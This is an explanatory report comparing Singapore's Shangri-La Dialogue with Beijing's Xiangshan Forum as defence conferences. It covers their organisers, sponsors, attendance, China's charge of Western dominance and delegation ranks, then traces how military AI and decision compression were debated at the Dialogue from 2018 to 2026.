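# The Shangri-La Dialogue and the Beijing Xiangshan Forum on military AI

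## Who runs the two forums and who attends

The IISS Shangri-La Dialogue and the Beijing Xiangshan Forum are annual conferences on international security. Defence ministers, military officers and scholars attend both. The Dialogue meets in Singapore around the end of May, and the Forum meets in Beijing in the autumn. Both cover wars, territorial disputes, nuclear weapons and, increasingly, military AI, which is the use of artificial intelligence in weapons, intelligence work and command. Chinese officials promote the Forum as an open alternative to the Dialogue, which they say the West dominates.

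The Shangri-La Dialogue (the Dialogue) has met in Singapore every year since 2002, except in the pandemic years, and held its 23rd edition on 29–31 May 2026. The Beijing Xiangshan Forum (Xiangshan), named after the Fragrant Hills outside the city, began in 2006 and held its 13th edition on 15–17 September 2026.

### The organisers

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, organises the Dialogue. In its report on the 2024 meeting, IISS (2024) describes itself as independent, with members from over 90 countries and no allegiance to any government. The institute runs the programme, but the Dialogue relies a good deal on Singapore's government, which supports the whole process. Singapore's defence minister hosts roundtables for visiting ministers, and its president gives a reception.

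Xiangshan's two hosts are both part of or close to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. One, the China Association for Military Science, is subordinate to a PLA academy, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy*.

The affiliation of the other host, the China Institute for International Strategic Studies (CIISS), is less clear. *China, Soft Power & Multilateralism* (Racicot, Simpson and MacDonald, 2025), a paper for a Canadian defence institute, ties it to the Foreign Ministry. This is probably wrong. The Foreign Ministry has a think tank with a similar name, the China Institute of International Studies, but The Korea Times (2020) lists the two separately and links Xiangshan to CIISS. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Military Think Tanks* ranks CIISS among the most prominent military ones. *China*, a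 profile on the website of the peacekeeping network Challenges Forum, describes CIISS as a "non-governmental academic organization" that advises the government and the military, and pairs it with the Defence Ministry's Peacekeeping Office. The "non-governmental" label is doubtful, because Admiral Sun Jianguo chaired CIISS from 2013 to 2018 and was also a deputy chief of the PLA's top staff for most of that time. This evidence doesn't prove that the Defence Ministry is the institute's formal parent, but it connects CIISS to the military rather than the Foreign Ministry.

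China's Defence Ministry is also directly involved in the forum. Its spokesman announced the dates, theme and session topics for 2026 at a press conference, according to the ministry's *第十三届北京香山论坛将在北京国际会议中心举行* (2026). Nimbalkar's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, an article for an Indian military think tank, cites PLA senior colonel Zhou Bo's view that the ministry has directly shaped the forum since 2014.

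### Who pays

Defence and technology companies pay for part of the Dialogue. IISS thanks them in four tiers in its 2024 report, which does not list the amounts they paid. Airbus, BAE Systems, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab were among the lead sponsors. The second tier included Google, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Northrop Grumman and Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons, was in the third tier, as was the Emirati arms group EDGE. Most of the companies are American or European. A few are from elsewhere, such as Singapore's ST Engineering and Japan's Asahi Shimbun, but none are from China.

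The institute's own records show that Palantir was a sponsor in 2024. For later years, the evidence comes from the Singapore news site Mothership, whose *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026) names Palantir as a sponsor again in 2025 and Helsing, a German maker of military AI and drones, as one of the sponsors in 2026. These firms have an obvious interest in how ministers think about military AI. They also get some access for their money, since the 2026 programme set aside an invitation-only lunch for sponsors. A list of sponsors can't show whether they influence the choice of subjects or speakers.

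It is less clear who pays for Xiangshan. The state newspaper China Daily (2015) reports that the China Association for Military Science expanded the forum in 2014 "with support of the Ministry of National Defense", which could mean money, staff or permission. Racicot and colleagues describe exhibitions of military goods and technology as an integral part of the agenda, with the visiting delegations as potential customers. *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Chaturvedy, 2018) also lists a larger arms market among China's aims for the event. How much China sells this way is uncertain. Racicot and colleagues cite "arms sales" to Ethiopia in 2024 as proof of success, but the agreement they describe is a memorandum on technology transfer, cooperation on equipment and capacity building.

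### Who may speak

Diplomats sort such meetings by "track". Track 1 meetings are between governments. Track 2 meetings are unofficial. Scholars, journalists and former officials attend them, and any serving officials speak only for themselves. Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with scholars and other non-officials.

Writers on the two forums use these labels loosely, and some put Xiangshan in Track 1. The organisers' own accounts are clearer. China's Ministry of National Defense calls Xiangshan a Track 1.5 platform that grew out of a Track 2 exchange between think tanks. IISS calls the Dialogue "primarily" Track 1 because it reserves speaking roles for government officials. The qualifier is needed because business people, analysts and journalists also attend and question the ministers, and officials and officers made up only somewhat more than half of the delegates in 2024. The Dialogue would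 also be Track 1.5 if it were classified by its audience rather than its speakers.

At both forums, a plenary is a session for all delegates, usually with ministers as speakers. A special session, which the Chinese organisers mostly call a "parallel session", is a smaller panel on one subject, held at the same time as others. The Dialogue starts on a Friday evening with a keynote address, which Vietnam's president, Tô Lâm, gave in 2026. Plenaries fill most of the weekend. The agenda in the Canon Institute for Global Studies' *IISS SHANGRI-LA DIALOGUE 23rd Asia Security Summit, Singapore* (2026) allotted the first 55 minutes of Saturday morning to the United States and 55 minutes of Sunday morning to a session on China's partnerships. The China session was cancelled at the last moment, which left six plenaries.

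Speakers at the Dialogue take questions from the floor, and the questions aren't always friendly. After President Ferdinand Marcos Jr of the Philippines gave the keynote in 2024, a PLA major general, Xu Hui, asked him about the claim that recent Philippine actions had put regional peace at risk. A *Financial Times* correspondent then asked whether China would cross a red line if its coastguard killed a Filipino sailor with water cannon. Marcos replied that it almost certainly would. The Reuters report *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit* (Kok and Torode, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "free-wheeling informal gathering", presumably because of exchanges like these.

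The special sessions cover subjects that need more detail. IISS ran six in 2024, as live-streamed roundtables, and three in 2026, all at the same hour on Saturday. One of the 2026 sessions was on threats to strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. The phrase also appeared in the title of a Xiangshan plenary that September. In the debate on military AI, "decision compression" means that AI shortens the time commanders have to assess a situation before they act, and "human control" is the requirement that people, not machines, decide whether to use force. States disagree on what human control demands.

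Xiangshan's programme is more crowded. In 2026 it had four plenaries and eight parallel sessions, with a China-Africa security forum alongside. *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026), a report in the state-run *Global Times*, describes a first day of expert discussions attended by around 200 scholars, before the formal opening on the second. Xiangshan also has formats that the Dialogue lacks. For 2024, the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV World listed six seminars, along with "high-end interviews" and a seminar for young officers and scholars. Scholars therefore have a bigger part in the programme in Beijing than in Singapore, though ministers and generals still give the main speeches. Wu Shicun, who heads a Chinese maritime research centre, told the *Global Times* that even the defence minister of a small developing country gets a chance to speak.

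IISS by convention sets no overall theme for the Dialogue, while Xiangshan has one every year (in 2026, "Build Consensus on Stability, Advance Security Governance Together"). Xiangshan's organisers also use the event to promote the Global Security Initiative, Xi Jinping's 2022 programme for international security, which opposes military blocs. Racicot and colleagues judge that the initiative has produced few concrete measures so far. It still came up repeatedly at the 2024 forum, where Xi mentioned it in his letter and one first-day event was devoted entirely to it.

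### Private meetings and what they can settle

Much of the business at both forums happens away from the stage. At the Dialogue, ministers meet over lunch at roundtables that other delegates can't attend. Singapore's defence minister hosted 31 visiting ministers and representatives at one of these in 2026, according to the country's Ministry of Defence in *Ministers Agree on Importance of Credible Partnerships to Secure Global Peace*. Governments also hold private bilateral meetings. IISS arranged 91 of them in 2024 and believes many more took place without its help. One of these brought together the defence chiefs of the United States and China, who had not held face-to-face talks for a year and a half.

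In Beijing, the host government takes part in many of the talks. Racicot and colleagues list the meetings that senior PLA officers held around the 2024 forum with Singapore, Cambodia, Vietnam, South Africa, Pakistan, Myanmar and others. The memorandum with Ethiopia came out of one such meeting. A small country's defence chief who attends can expect time with a Chinese general, which may be as strong a reason to go as any session on the programme.

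Neither forum is a treaty body, so neither can bind a state, and a minister's speech at either one creates no obligation. Nimbalkar accepts that IISS can't commit any government to a position through the Dialogue, but argues that Xiangshan's hosts are close enough to the Chinese state to turn discussion into policy. That may be true of Chinese policy, although the article names no directive that began as a discussion at Xiangshan. The hosts still couldn't commit the other governments attending. Any force the Ethiopian memorandum has comes from two armed forces having signed it.

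### Preparatory meetings

Each forum has a smaller meeting some months beforehand. The Dialogue's is the Sherpa Meeting, named after the diplomatic term for officials who prepare a summit. It takes place in Singapore in January, with the Singapore government's support. Senior defence officials and military officers from participating countries discuss current problems and, in the institute's words, "shape the agenda for the next Dialogue". The 14th meeting ran from 18 to 20 January 2026. *Chan Chun Sing* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, mentions that academics were also in the audience.

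Xiangshan's counterpart is the newer navigator meeting, which Racicot and colleagues date to 2024. More than 120 representatives, experts and scholars from over 40 countries and international organisations attended the May 2026 meeting, according to *Beijing Xiangshan Forum navigator meeting tackles global hotspot issues* (Jiang, 2026). The meeting was intended to contribute ideas on security governance, but it is not clear how far foreign participants can change the September programme. Nimbalkar writes about the May meeting as if it were the 2026 forum itself, so readers could easily mistake the May attendance figures for those of the main event.

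### Growth and headcounts

The Xiangshan Forum began in 2006 as a Track 2 meeting of 24 delegates from 12 countries, and for the next few years it met every second year. It became a Track 1.5 event in November 2014, as China sought more influence in Asian security. China Daily's *NO.9 Xiangshan Forum was upgraded to a track-1.5 event* (2014) reported more than 300 representatives that year, with official delegations from 47 countries and four international organisations. Around 60 delegations and 130 scholars were expected in 2015. The forum was by then supposed to be annual, but the sixth edition was held in 2015 and the eighth in 2018, so it must have skipped a year. The ninth took place in October 2019, after which the pandemic stopped the forum until 2023.

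Reported attendance at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum rose sharply between 2024 and 2025. For 2024, VOV World reported more than 500 official delegates and another 200 experts. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens to facilitate dialogue* (Wu, 2025) reported over 1,800 registered participants a year later. Attendance may have more than doubled, but some of the increase probably comes from counting "registered participants", a wider category than delegates and experts. In September 2026, the *Global Times* reported official delegations from "nearly 100 countries, regions and international organizations". That total includes organisations as well as states, so fewer than 100 countries sent delegations.

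The Dialogue has stayed about the same size, with 571 delegates in 2023 and 581 in 2024, not counting more than 300 journalists. For 2026, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Hegseth Applauds Allies, Prods China at Shangri-La Dialogue* put attendance at nearly 600 people from 40 countries. *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2026), published the day before the opening, listed 44 countries and 54 ministerial-level delegates as expected. The 44 covers only countries, so it isn't directly comparable with Xiangshan's "nearly 100". Some governments must have sent more than one ministerial-level delegate, since there were more delegates at that level than countries. They can't all have been defence ministers, since IISS counted only 32 ministers in 2024, when 50 governments took part.

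## The 2014 dispute and China's charge of Western dominance

Until 2014 Xiangshan was a small exchange between scholars and PLA officers, and it didn't compete with the Dialogue. That changed partly because of a quarrel at the 2014 Dialogue in Singapore. The American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, criticised China's policy in the South China Sea, where Chinese claims overlap with those of several neighbours. *The Xiangshan Forum and Asia's 'New Security Architecture'*, a 2015 article from RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes the response by General Wang Guanzhong of the PLA as a "fist-thumping outburst". Beijing then briefly debated whether China should keep attending the Dialogue.

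China kept attending the Shangri-La Dialogue, and sent Admiral Sun Jianguo in May 2015. But in November 2014 it also turned the Xiangshan Forum into an annual meeting with officials. Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China who attended the forum, wrote for AMTI, a maritime-security project at a Washington think tank, that Hagel's speech "apparently precipitated" the decision. The dispute probably sped up a change China already wanted. Xi Jinping had argued in May 2014, before Hagel spoke, that Asians should look after Asia's security, and Chinese officials repeated the message at Xiangshan that November.

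Glaser also reports that a PLA officer said privately that China wanted a meeting with a broader range of countries, whose representatives would criticise American policies as well as Chinese ones. This is a second-hand account from one unnamed officer, but it fits what happened. A Russian scholar accused the United States of instigating the crisis in Ukraine, and Chinese speakers condemned American alliances. Senior defence officials from Singapore, Malaysia, Myanmar and the Philippines indirectly criticised China by raising the tensions in the South China Sea, though none named China as the cause.

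According to Racicot and colleagues, Chinese officials publicly make the broader argument that many non-Western countries can't voice their dissatisfaction at other forums because the West dominates them. Applied to the Dialogue, the charge is that a Western body sets the agenda, Western narratives dominate the debate, and developing countries get little voice.

### Who sets the agenda

China's charge that the West dominates the agenda is mostly true. Singapore and other governments have some input, but a London institute with mostly Western sponsors runs the programme.

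The usual Chinese complaint is about the order of speakers. The American defence secretary speaks first on the first day, and the Chinese speaker goes first on the second. Zhou (2019), in *The Importance of Xiangshan Forum for Beijing*, argued that this lets America and its allies "speak ill" of China and ensures a Chinese counterattack the next day. But the order also gives China a privilege that only the United States shares. In 2026, no other country was given a plenary about its own policies. Before the meeting, the Asia Media Centre (2026) in New Zealand expected the Chinese session to put Beijing "centre stage" whether or not its minister came. The session never took place, possibly because China had sent nobody senior enough to lead it.

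The Xiangshan Forum is less independent of government than the Shangri-La Dialogue. Racicot and colleagues point out that independent organisations run most security forums, while bodies close to the PLA run Xiangshan. The London institute that runs Shangri-La can at least disagree with the British government, but it is hard to imagine Xiangshan's hosts disagreeing with the Chinese government.

### Whose views dominate the debate

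Speakers in Singapore do talk about China a lot, often critically. RUSI noted in 2015 that the discussions increasingly focused on Chinese assertiveness, which irritated Beijing. Ma and Hiciano (2026), in *Shangri-La Dialogue Ends Amid Growing Concerns Over China*, a report for TaiwanPlus, found that much of the 2026 meeting centred on China's military expansion, though a Taiwanese broadcaster would be especially likely to notice this. The American speech had become milder. *Making Shao-Lin out of Shangri-La* (2026), a comment from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, counted 27 mentions of China or its Communist Party in the 2025 speech by Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, and seven in his 2026 speech.

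Criticism of China isn't necessarily a Western narrative, since some of the sharpest comes from Asian governments that have their own disputes with Beijing, such as the Philippines in 2024. In 2026 Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, rejected Chinese talk of Japan's "new militarism" by pointing out that China has nuclear weapons and strategic bombers and Japan has neither.

Western ministers don't agree with each other either. Hegseth dismissed talk of a rules-based order that has no force behind it, and told the conference that the region needed "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs". Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, replied indirectly that smaller states have agency when the rules apply, and that no state in the room gains when rules give way to power. New Zealand's minister made the same point more gently. In the commentary *The 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, Hou (2026),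 a postgraduate student in Singapore who covered the event for a Chinese media company, interprets these remarks as pushback from two of Washington's closest partners. Modern Diplomacy's *23rd IISS Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) contrasts Hegseth's speech with a plenary speech by the secretary-general of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and raises the question of whether the United States and most of South-East Asia now see regional security differently.

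Chinese speakers took part in two of the three special sessions in 2026. Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, spoke on strategic stability and criticised Japan and AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, spoke on coastal security. According to *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), a syndicated article in The Tribune that is openly hostile to China, Cui used the American phrase "free and open" and said the region should be so "for all, not just for a few".

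Chinese officials can make their case in Singapore, but in 2026 they made it to a smaller audience than Hegseth and Koizumi, who spoke in plenaries. This was largely China's own doing, because a Chinese minister could have used the plenary slot.

### How much voice developing countries get

At the 2026 Dialogue, Meng complained that developed countries are over-represented in global security governance and developing ones "severely under-represented". The complaint can also be checked against the Dialogue's own speakers.

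Most of the plenary line-up is on record. In *Remarks at the 23rd IISS Shangri-La Dialogue*, Kao (2026) greeted the other speakers in the second plenary. *Mr Chan* (2026), a notice from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), lists those in the sixth, and Kanehara's *The Report on the IISS Shangri-La Dialogue 23rd Asia Security Summit* (2026) covers the third and fifth. The only speaker known for certain in the fourth is the secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security body that includes China and Russia. This was the SCO's first appearance, according to its *SCO Secretary-General takes part in the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore* (2026).

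| Session at the 2026 Dialogue | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Keynote | Vietnam |
| First plenary | United States |
| Second plenary | ASEAN, New Zealand, Lithuania |
| Third plenary | Australia, Qatar, France |
| Special address | Timor-Leste |
| Fourth plenary | SCO (incomplete) |
| Fifth plenary | Japan, Malaysia, Netherlands |
| Sixth plenary | Singapore, NATO, Philippines |

Half of the 14 known plenary speakers came from Western governments or NATO, or slightly more than half if Japan counts as part of the West. Europe and NATO had four speakers at a conference on Asian security, as many as all the states of East and South-East Asia. Only two of the 14, from Malaysia and the Philippines, represented the government of a developing country, though ASEAN and the SCO have many developing members.

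China isn't alone in noticing this. Kanehara, who attended with the Japan Coast Guard's delegation, complained that the plenary on Asia's maritime security had no speaker from East or South Asia, that three of the five speakers on coastal security came from Europe and the United States, and that the speakers in the sessions covered did not reflect Asia enough. This is a little unfair to the fifth plenary, where two of the three speakers were Asian, but the complaint carries some weight because it comes from an American ally's delegate.

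The keynote and the special address partly offset the imbalance, because both went to presidents of developing countries, who had the stage to themselves. Vietnam's Tô Lâm used the keynote to warn against a "Might Makes Right" world in which small countries are caught between competing powers, as Acton (2026) reported in *Shangri-La Dialogue Opens in Singapore*. José Ramos-Horta of Timor-Leste, one of the region's smallest states, had half an hour on Saturday afternoon for the special address. These two slots make it hard to describe the conference as closed to developing countries.

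But both presidents are South-East Asian. The confirmed speakers listed in ADJ's *Singapore Hosts 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), an article in a Malaysian defence magazine, also include Indians, Pakistanis and Indonesians, but nobody from an African or Latin American government. Chile did have a speaker on a special session in 2025, according to the transcript in IISS's *Cooperative Maritime Security in the Asia-Pacific* (2025).

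No complete list of Xiangshan's 2026 plenary speakers is available, so a matching count isn't possible. *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (Feng and Li, 2026) names some participants in the plenaries on the first formal day: defence ministers from Vietnam, Thailand, Singapore, Cambodia and Belarus, and senior officials from Russia, France, Saudi Arabia, the United Nations, ASEAN and the SCO. France is the only Western government among them. A state newspaper chose the names, so the actual proportion of Western speakers may differ.

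The strongest part of China's case is that the programme also gives developing countries more room. One of the four plenaries in 2026 was about their "role and vision", according to *Upcoming Xiangshan Forum in Beijing to focus on advancing stability, security* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Zhou recalls that the defence minister of the Maldives spoke in 2015, which is rare at a major forum.

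However, delegates at Xiangshan are less senior on average. China expected more than 60 ministers, military chiefs or higher-ranking delegates in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nearly 100 countries, regions, international organizations to attend upcoming Xiangshan Forum* (2026). The Dialogue, with about half as many countries as Xiangshan, expected almost as many delegates at ministerial level alone. Singapore's Ministry of Defence also counted more than 42 military chiefs and senior defence officials.

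### Whether Xiangshan is more open

Critics have long described Xiangshan as a scripted event with a friendly audience. In 2015 RUSI found the plenaries full of platitudes such as "win-win collaboration", with little mention of the disputes that made cooperation necessary. Most of the 14 visiting defence ministers were happy to defer to China, and three of the four plenaries had no Western speakers. By that measure, Xiangshan in 2015 was more one-sided than the Dialogue was in 2026. In RUSI's view, only Americans spoke frankly about power.

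Racicot and colleagues make a similar criticism of the 2024 Xiangshan Forum. They argue that China's critics mostly stay away and that those who come are less likely to criticise it in public, so China can steer the discussion and create an "illusion of consensus". At the forum, Russia's deputy defence minister accused the United States of building blocs in Asia to prepare for war. At the Shangri-La Dialogue, by contrast, China receives about as much criticism as it gives.

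Western governments are partly responsible for this. They can hardly expect to hear their views from the main stage if they send junior officials or nobody. Zhou, who defends the forum, called the near-absence of high-powered Western delegations its "white elephant in the room".

More recent evidence fits the "scripted" label less well. *What Xiangshan's progress tells us about Chinese power* (Choong, 2025) described fierce arguments between American and Chinese scholars at the 2025 forum. Ukraine's defence attaché and other officials walked out while a Russian minister was speaking. Participants crowded round a Japanese professor and asked provocative questions about Japan's wartime history. Choong thought all this could well have happened at the Dialogue, and concluded that Xiangshan had matured.

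The Xiangshan Forum may have been less scripted from the start than its reputation suggests. Glaser attended a 2014 panel on maritime disputes that included "heated exchanges" about American policy. RUSI complained the following year about the plenaries, where ministers read prepared speeches, but smaller panels are livelier at most conferences.

There were public clashes in 2026 as well. Tian (2026), in *China's stage for peace brings dialogue, debate and dilemma*, describes an Iranian general wagging a finger as he denounced American and Israeli violations of Iran's sovereignty. Saudi prince Turki al-Faisal, sitting beside him, had just accused Iran of violating Saudi Arabia's. Russian and Ukrainian representatives shared a stage, according to Feng and Li. The forum also held closed-door seminars on subjects such as Ukraine and the Middle East. A British participant told Xinhua's *China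 Focus* (2026) that Russians and Ukrainians sat at the same table in one of these seminars in 2025. Xiangshan brings in more of the parties to the war in Ukraine than the Dialogue, which Russia did not attend between its 2022 invasion and the 2024 forum in Beijing.

American scholars also speak at the forum. In 2026 David Finkelstein of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, discussed US-China relations on stage with Cui Tiankai. Chad Sbragia, a former Pentagon official, spoke a year earlier, but his message suited the hosts. Sim reports in *Pete Hegseth signalled ‘significant shift’ in US China policy, says ex-Pentagon official* that Sbragia told the audience Hegseth's language about not seeking conflict with China was unprecedented. The Japanese guest whom Feng and Shen quote at greatest length in 2026 was Yukio Hatoyama, a former prime minister who criticised Japan's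 current leader over Taiwan. This looks like the selection of friendly voices that Racicot and colleagues describe.

Xiangshan has become a place for open argument, but most of these public quarrels were about the conduct of Russia, Iran, Israel, the United States or Japan rather than that of China, the host. The main exception is the arguments between American and Chinese scholars, who can speak more freely than ministers. There is no clear example from 2025 or 2026 of a foreign minister or general criticising China by name from the Xiangshan stage, as President Marcos did at the Dialogue.

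### Dong Jun's absences from Singapore

China's defence minister, Dong Jun, spoke at the Dialogue in 2024 but missed the next two. Earlier ministers had also attended, including Wei Fenghe, who answered 21 questions there in 2019. Zhou took this as proof of the PLA's confidence. Rear Admiral Hu Gangfeng, a vice-president of the National Defence University, led the delegation in 2025, and Meng, a professor at the university, led it in 2026.

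One explanation is the purge of China's senior military. The Tribune notes that Wei and his successor, Li Shangfu, were detained and given suspended death sentences, and suggests that senior figures may not want to travel to Singapore or may not have permission. The purge could have made Dong cautious, but it can't be the full explanation, because he stayed in office, met foreign ministers at Xiangshan in 2025 and gave the keynote there in 2026.

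China may also have wanted to spare Dong public criticism. When he answered questions after his 2024 speech with a long statement on Taiwan, the chair, IISS director-general Bastian Giegerich, repeatedly interrupted him. Hou thinks that footage of the exchange, which spread widely on Chinese social media, convinced many in the defence establishment that the Dialogue was unfriendly. According to the Takshashila Institution, Cui gave a similar reason for the low-ranking delegation in 2026, saying it let China defend itself without giving Washington a senior official to question in public.

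Hou adds reasons specific to each year. In 2025 China reportedly wanted to avoid Hegseth, whose conduct it considered discourteous, until it had observed him longer. In 2026 Xi and President Trump had just held a friendly summit in Beijing, and a minister in Singapore would have had to repeat Chinese positions that might have damaged the goodwill. Sending a minister was also unlikely to stop American arms sales to Taiwan.

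Some analysts put more weight on China's confidence in its own forum. Raymond Kuo of the American think tank RAND told the German broadcaster DW, in a report carried by the Dhaka Tribune, that the two countries are "forum shopping": the United States prefers the Dialogue, China prefers Xiangshan, and each shows this by whom it sends. Having its own forum makes it easier for China to skip Singapore, but doesn't explain why it started doing so in 2025. China already had Xiangshan in 2019, 2023 and 2024, and Dong attended both forums in 2024. The wish to avoid a public grilling fits the timing better, and a Chinese delegate has supported that explanation.

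Benjamin Ho of RSIS, a graduate school and think tank in Singapore, argues that the absence reduced China's influence. Washington set out its expectations of the region first, and no Chinese minister was there to offer an alternative. Ho expects this to make it harder for China to win support for its own initiatives and to reassure its neighbours. He also thinks China missed a chance when Koizumi replied on militarism, since it could have used the stage to persuade sceptics as well as friends.

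Hou wrote in reply that China "did not lose much". Hegseth annoyed American partners without Chinese help, and Hou saw Japan, the Philippines and Singapore as the real winners. But Hou conceded that a Chinese minister who spoke forcefully about the war with Iran could have turned opinion in the room against Washington. China also faces a longer-term disadvantage. Singapore has set up a framework for protecting undersea infrastructure, with 17 signatories and no rule that excludes China, but if China joins such schemes late, it will have to accept rules that others wrote. The two commentators disagree less than their headlines suggest, though neither can measure the influence China might have had.

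### Whom Washington sends to Beijing

The United States also has a history of sending junior officials to Xiangshan. In 2024 Michael Chase, the deputy assistant secretary of defence for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led its delegation. Racicot and colleagues call this relatively low-level but in line with earlier years. The U.S. Department of War announced that Chase would also take part in the two countries' regular defence policy talks while in China.

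In 2025, the first forum of Trump's second term, Washington sent only the defence attaché from its embassy in Beijing. The rank rose again in 2026. The Global Times editorial *The continued resumption of China-US security dialogue sends multiple signals* (2026) quotes observers who considered the delegation "at a higher level than last year". The Chinese version cites reports that the Pentagon's principal director for China led the group, and acknowledges that this was within past practice. A principal director normally ranks below a deputy assistant secretary, so the delegation was probably still a little less senior than in 2024.

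The editorial treats the change as a sign that Washington is adjusting to Chinese strength. A simpler reading is that relations had improved since the summit. Shortly before the forum, the American commander in the Pacific had also held a first bilateral meeting with the head of the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, and those talks matter more than the rank of a conference delegate.

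The gap between the two forums is still large. Hegseth attended the Shangri-La Dialogue in both 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 he brought the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo. In 2019 Zhou could fairly say that the PLA at least had "the guts" to send senior people to a hostile forum while the West stayed away from Beijing, but by 2026 both governments were keeping their defence chiefs away from the other's preferred forum.

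## The Shangri-La Dialogue on military AI, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, IISS held its first special session on AI, "New Strategic Technologies and the Future of Conflict", which also covered cyberwarfare. According to Shephard's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*, written by the only media delegate in the room, experts warned that governments had to prepare before these threats developed too quickly for them to react in a crisis. Speakers made much the same argument in 2026, when they could cite real wars as evidence.

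Ministers were slower to take up the subject. In *Reflections from the 17th Shangri-La Dialogue*, Kwek (2018), who worked in a Singapore government foresight unit, noted that the special session was well attended but that no main plenary discussed new technologies in any depth. She found this understandable at a conference about geopolitics, but thought AI and robotics deserved a place in the plenaries, as counter-terrorism had gained one after also starting outside the traditional agenda. At a panel before the conference, Kori Schake, then the deputy head of IISS, said the technology is awkward for defence ministries partly because most of it comes from companies outside both government and the traditional arms industry.

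### The 2024 and 2025 sessions

The 2024 dialogue included a special session called "AI, Cyber Defence and Future Warfare". Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's military committee, raised the possibility of autonomous decision-making in armed forces. Mirjana Spoljaric also spoke, as president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war and promotes the law of armed conflict. She expected autonomous weapons to attack a wider range of targets over longer periods, with fewer chances for people to intervene. She also warned that AI was speeding up decisions about whom to attack beyond what human minds can follow, making those decisions worse and increasing the risk to civilians.

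Spoljaric (2024), in *Speech given by Mirjana Spoljaric*, proposed different remedies for these two problems. For autonomous weapons, she called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban those that behave unpredictably or target people, and strictly limit the rest. For AI that only advises commanders, she asked that human judgement remain central, especially where lives are at stake. Lam (2024), in a summary for Australia's parliament, says instead that she called for a treaty on both. The difference matters because much of the AI now used in war is advisory. Software that proposes a target for an officer to approve would fall outside the treaty Spoljaric described.

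In 2025 the dialogue devoted a full plenary to new technology, covering cyber, undersea and outer-space threats. France's armed forces minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said such a direct panel on the topic would have been unlikely three or four years earlier, and that a keynote speaker might soon devote a whole speech to it. AI itself received little attention, though. In *Cyber, Undersea and Outer-Space Defence Challenges*, Lecornu (2025) mentioned it once, in a list of technologies that required industrial partnerships. New Zealand's minister, Judith Collins, said that AI had made it harder to defend computer networks.

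The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made the more pointed remarks about AI that year in an earlier plenary on weapons proliferation. He warned that battlefield algorithms could misread an enemy's intent and that attackers could hack or deceive military command systems. The Star's *Cyber, space, sea threats require new rules, more cooperation* reports that he urged more countries to join the international discussions on responsible military AI that the Netherlands started with a 2023 summit in The Hague.

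In 2026, Mothership, whose team watched all the plenaries and two of the three special sessions, reported that AI came up in Tô Lâm's keynote, Ramos-Horta's special address and almost every other session. The longest discussion it describes was on 30 May, in the special session "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability". The four panellists were Spoljaric, the PLA's Meng Xiangqing, Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria of Pakistan and General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence. Firms that sell military AI help fund the Dialogue, but the panellists mostly warned about the technology.

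### Zakria on decision compression

Zakria, who leads an army corps and Pakistan's Army Rocket Force Command, argued most fully that AI shortens the time for decisions. He used the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat decisions developed by the American air force colonel John Boyd. A commander observes what is happening, works out what it means, chooses a response and carries it out, then begins again. The side that gets through the loop faster has an advantage, because its opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already changed. AI can sort sensor data and suggest responses much faster than a human staff, which gives armed forces a reason to want it.

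Zakria worried that the loop could become too fast for the people in it. According to Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026), he described a kind of fog in which "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough". People would then act irrationally and take extreme actions.

Faster machines may leave people with less time, even though a quicker warning should give them more. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

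Suppose a country's sensors pick up what looks like the start of an attack on its missile launchers. The enemy would need 12 minutes to find and hit the launchers, so commanders have that long to decide whether to fire the missiles before they lose them. Analysts take four minutes to turn the signal into a warning, which leaves eight. Checking the warning against a second radar takes another five, so if the alarm is false, the commanders find out with three minutes left.

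Now both countries adopt AI. The warning arrives after one minute instead of four, which by itself would leave commanders 11 minutes and make them safer than before. But the enemy's targeting software also lets it find and hit the launchers in four minutes instead of 12. The commanders now have three minutes, and the radar check still takes five, so they have to choose between firing on an unconfirmed warning and risking the loss of their missiles.

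| Illustrative timings, in minutes | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the enemy could hit the launchers | 12 | 4 |
| Time to produce a warning | 4 | 1 |
| Time left for checking | 8 | 3 |
| Time the check takes | 5 | 5 |
| Result if the alarm is false | Found in time | Found too late |

Decision compression in this sense depends on both sides. A faster warning system does harm only if the deadline moves earlier by more than the warning does, or if commanders respond by cutting back on checks. AI might also save time by speeding up the second check, and launchers that are harder to find would push the deadline back. A government could also decide never to fire on a warning alone, if it was confident that enough of its forces would survive an attack.

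A government without that confidence may be tempted to hand over the decision in advance. Ethos Institute's *The Militarisation of AI* quotes the scholar James Johnson, who warns that combat at machine speed could become too fast for commanders to control or even understand. If commanders lost control to machines, or delegated it beforehand, wars could escalate unintentionally.

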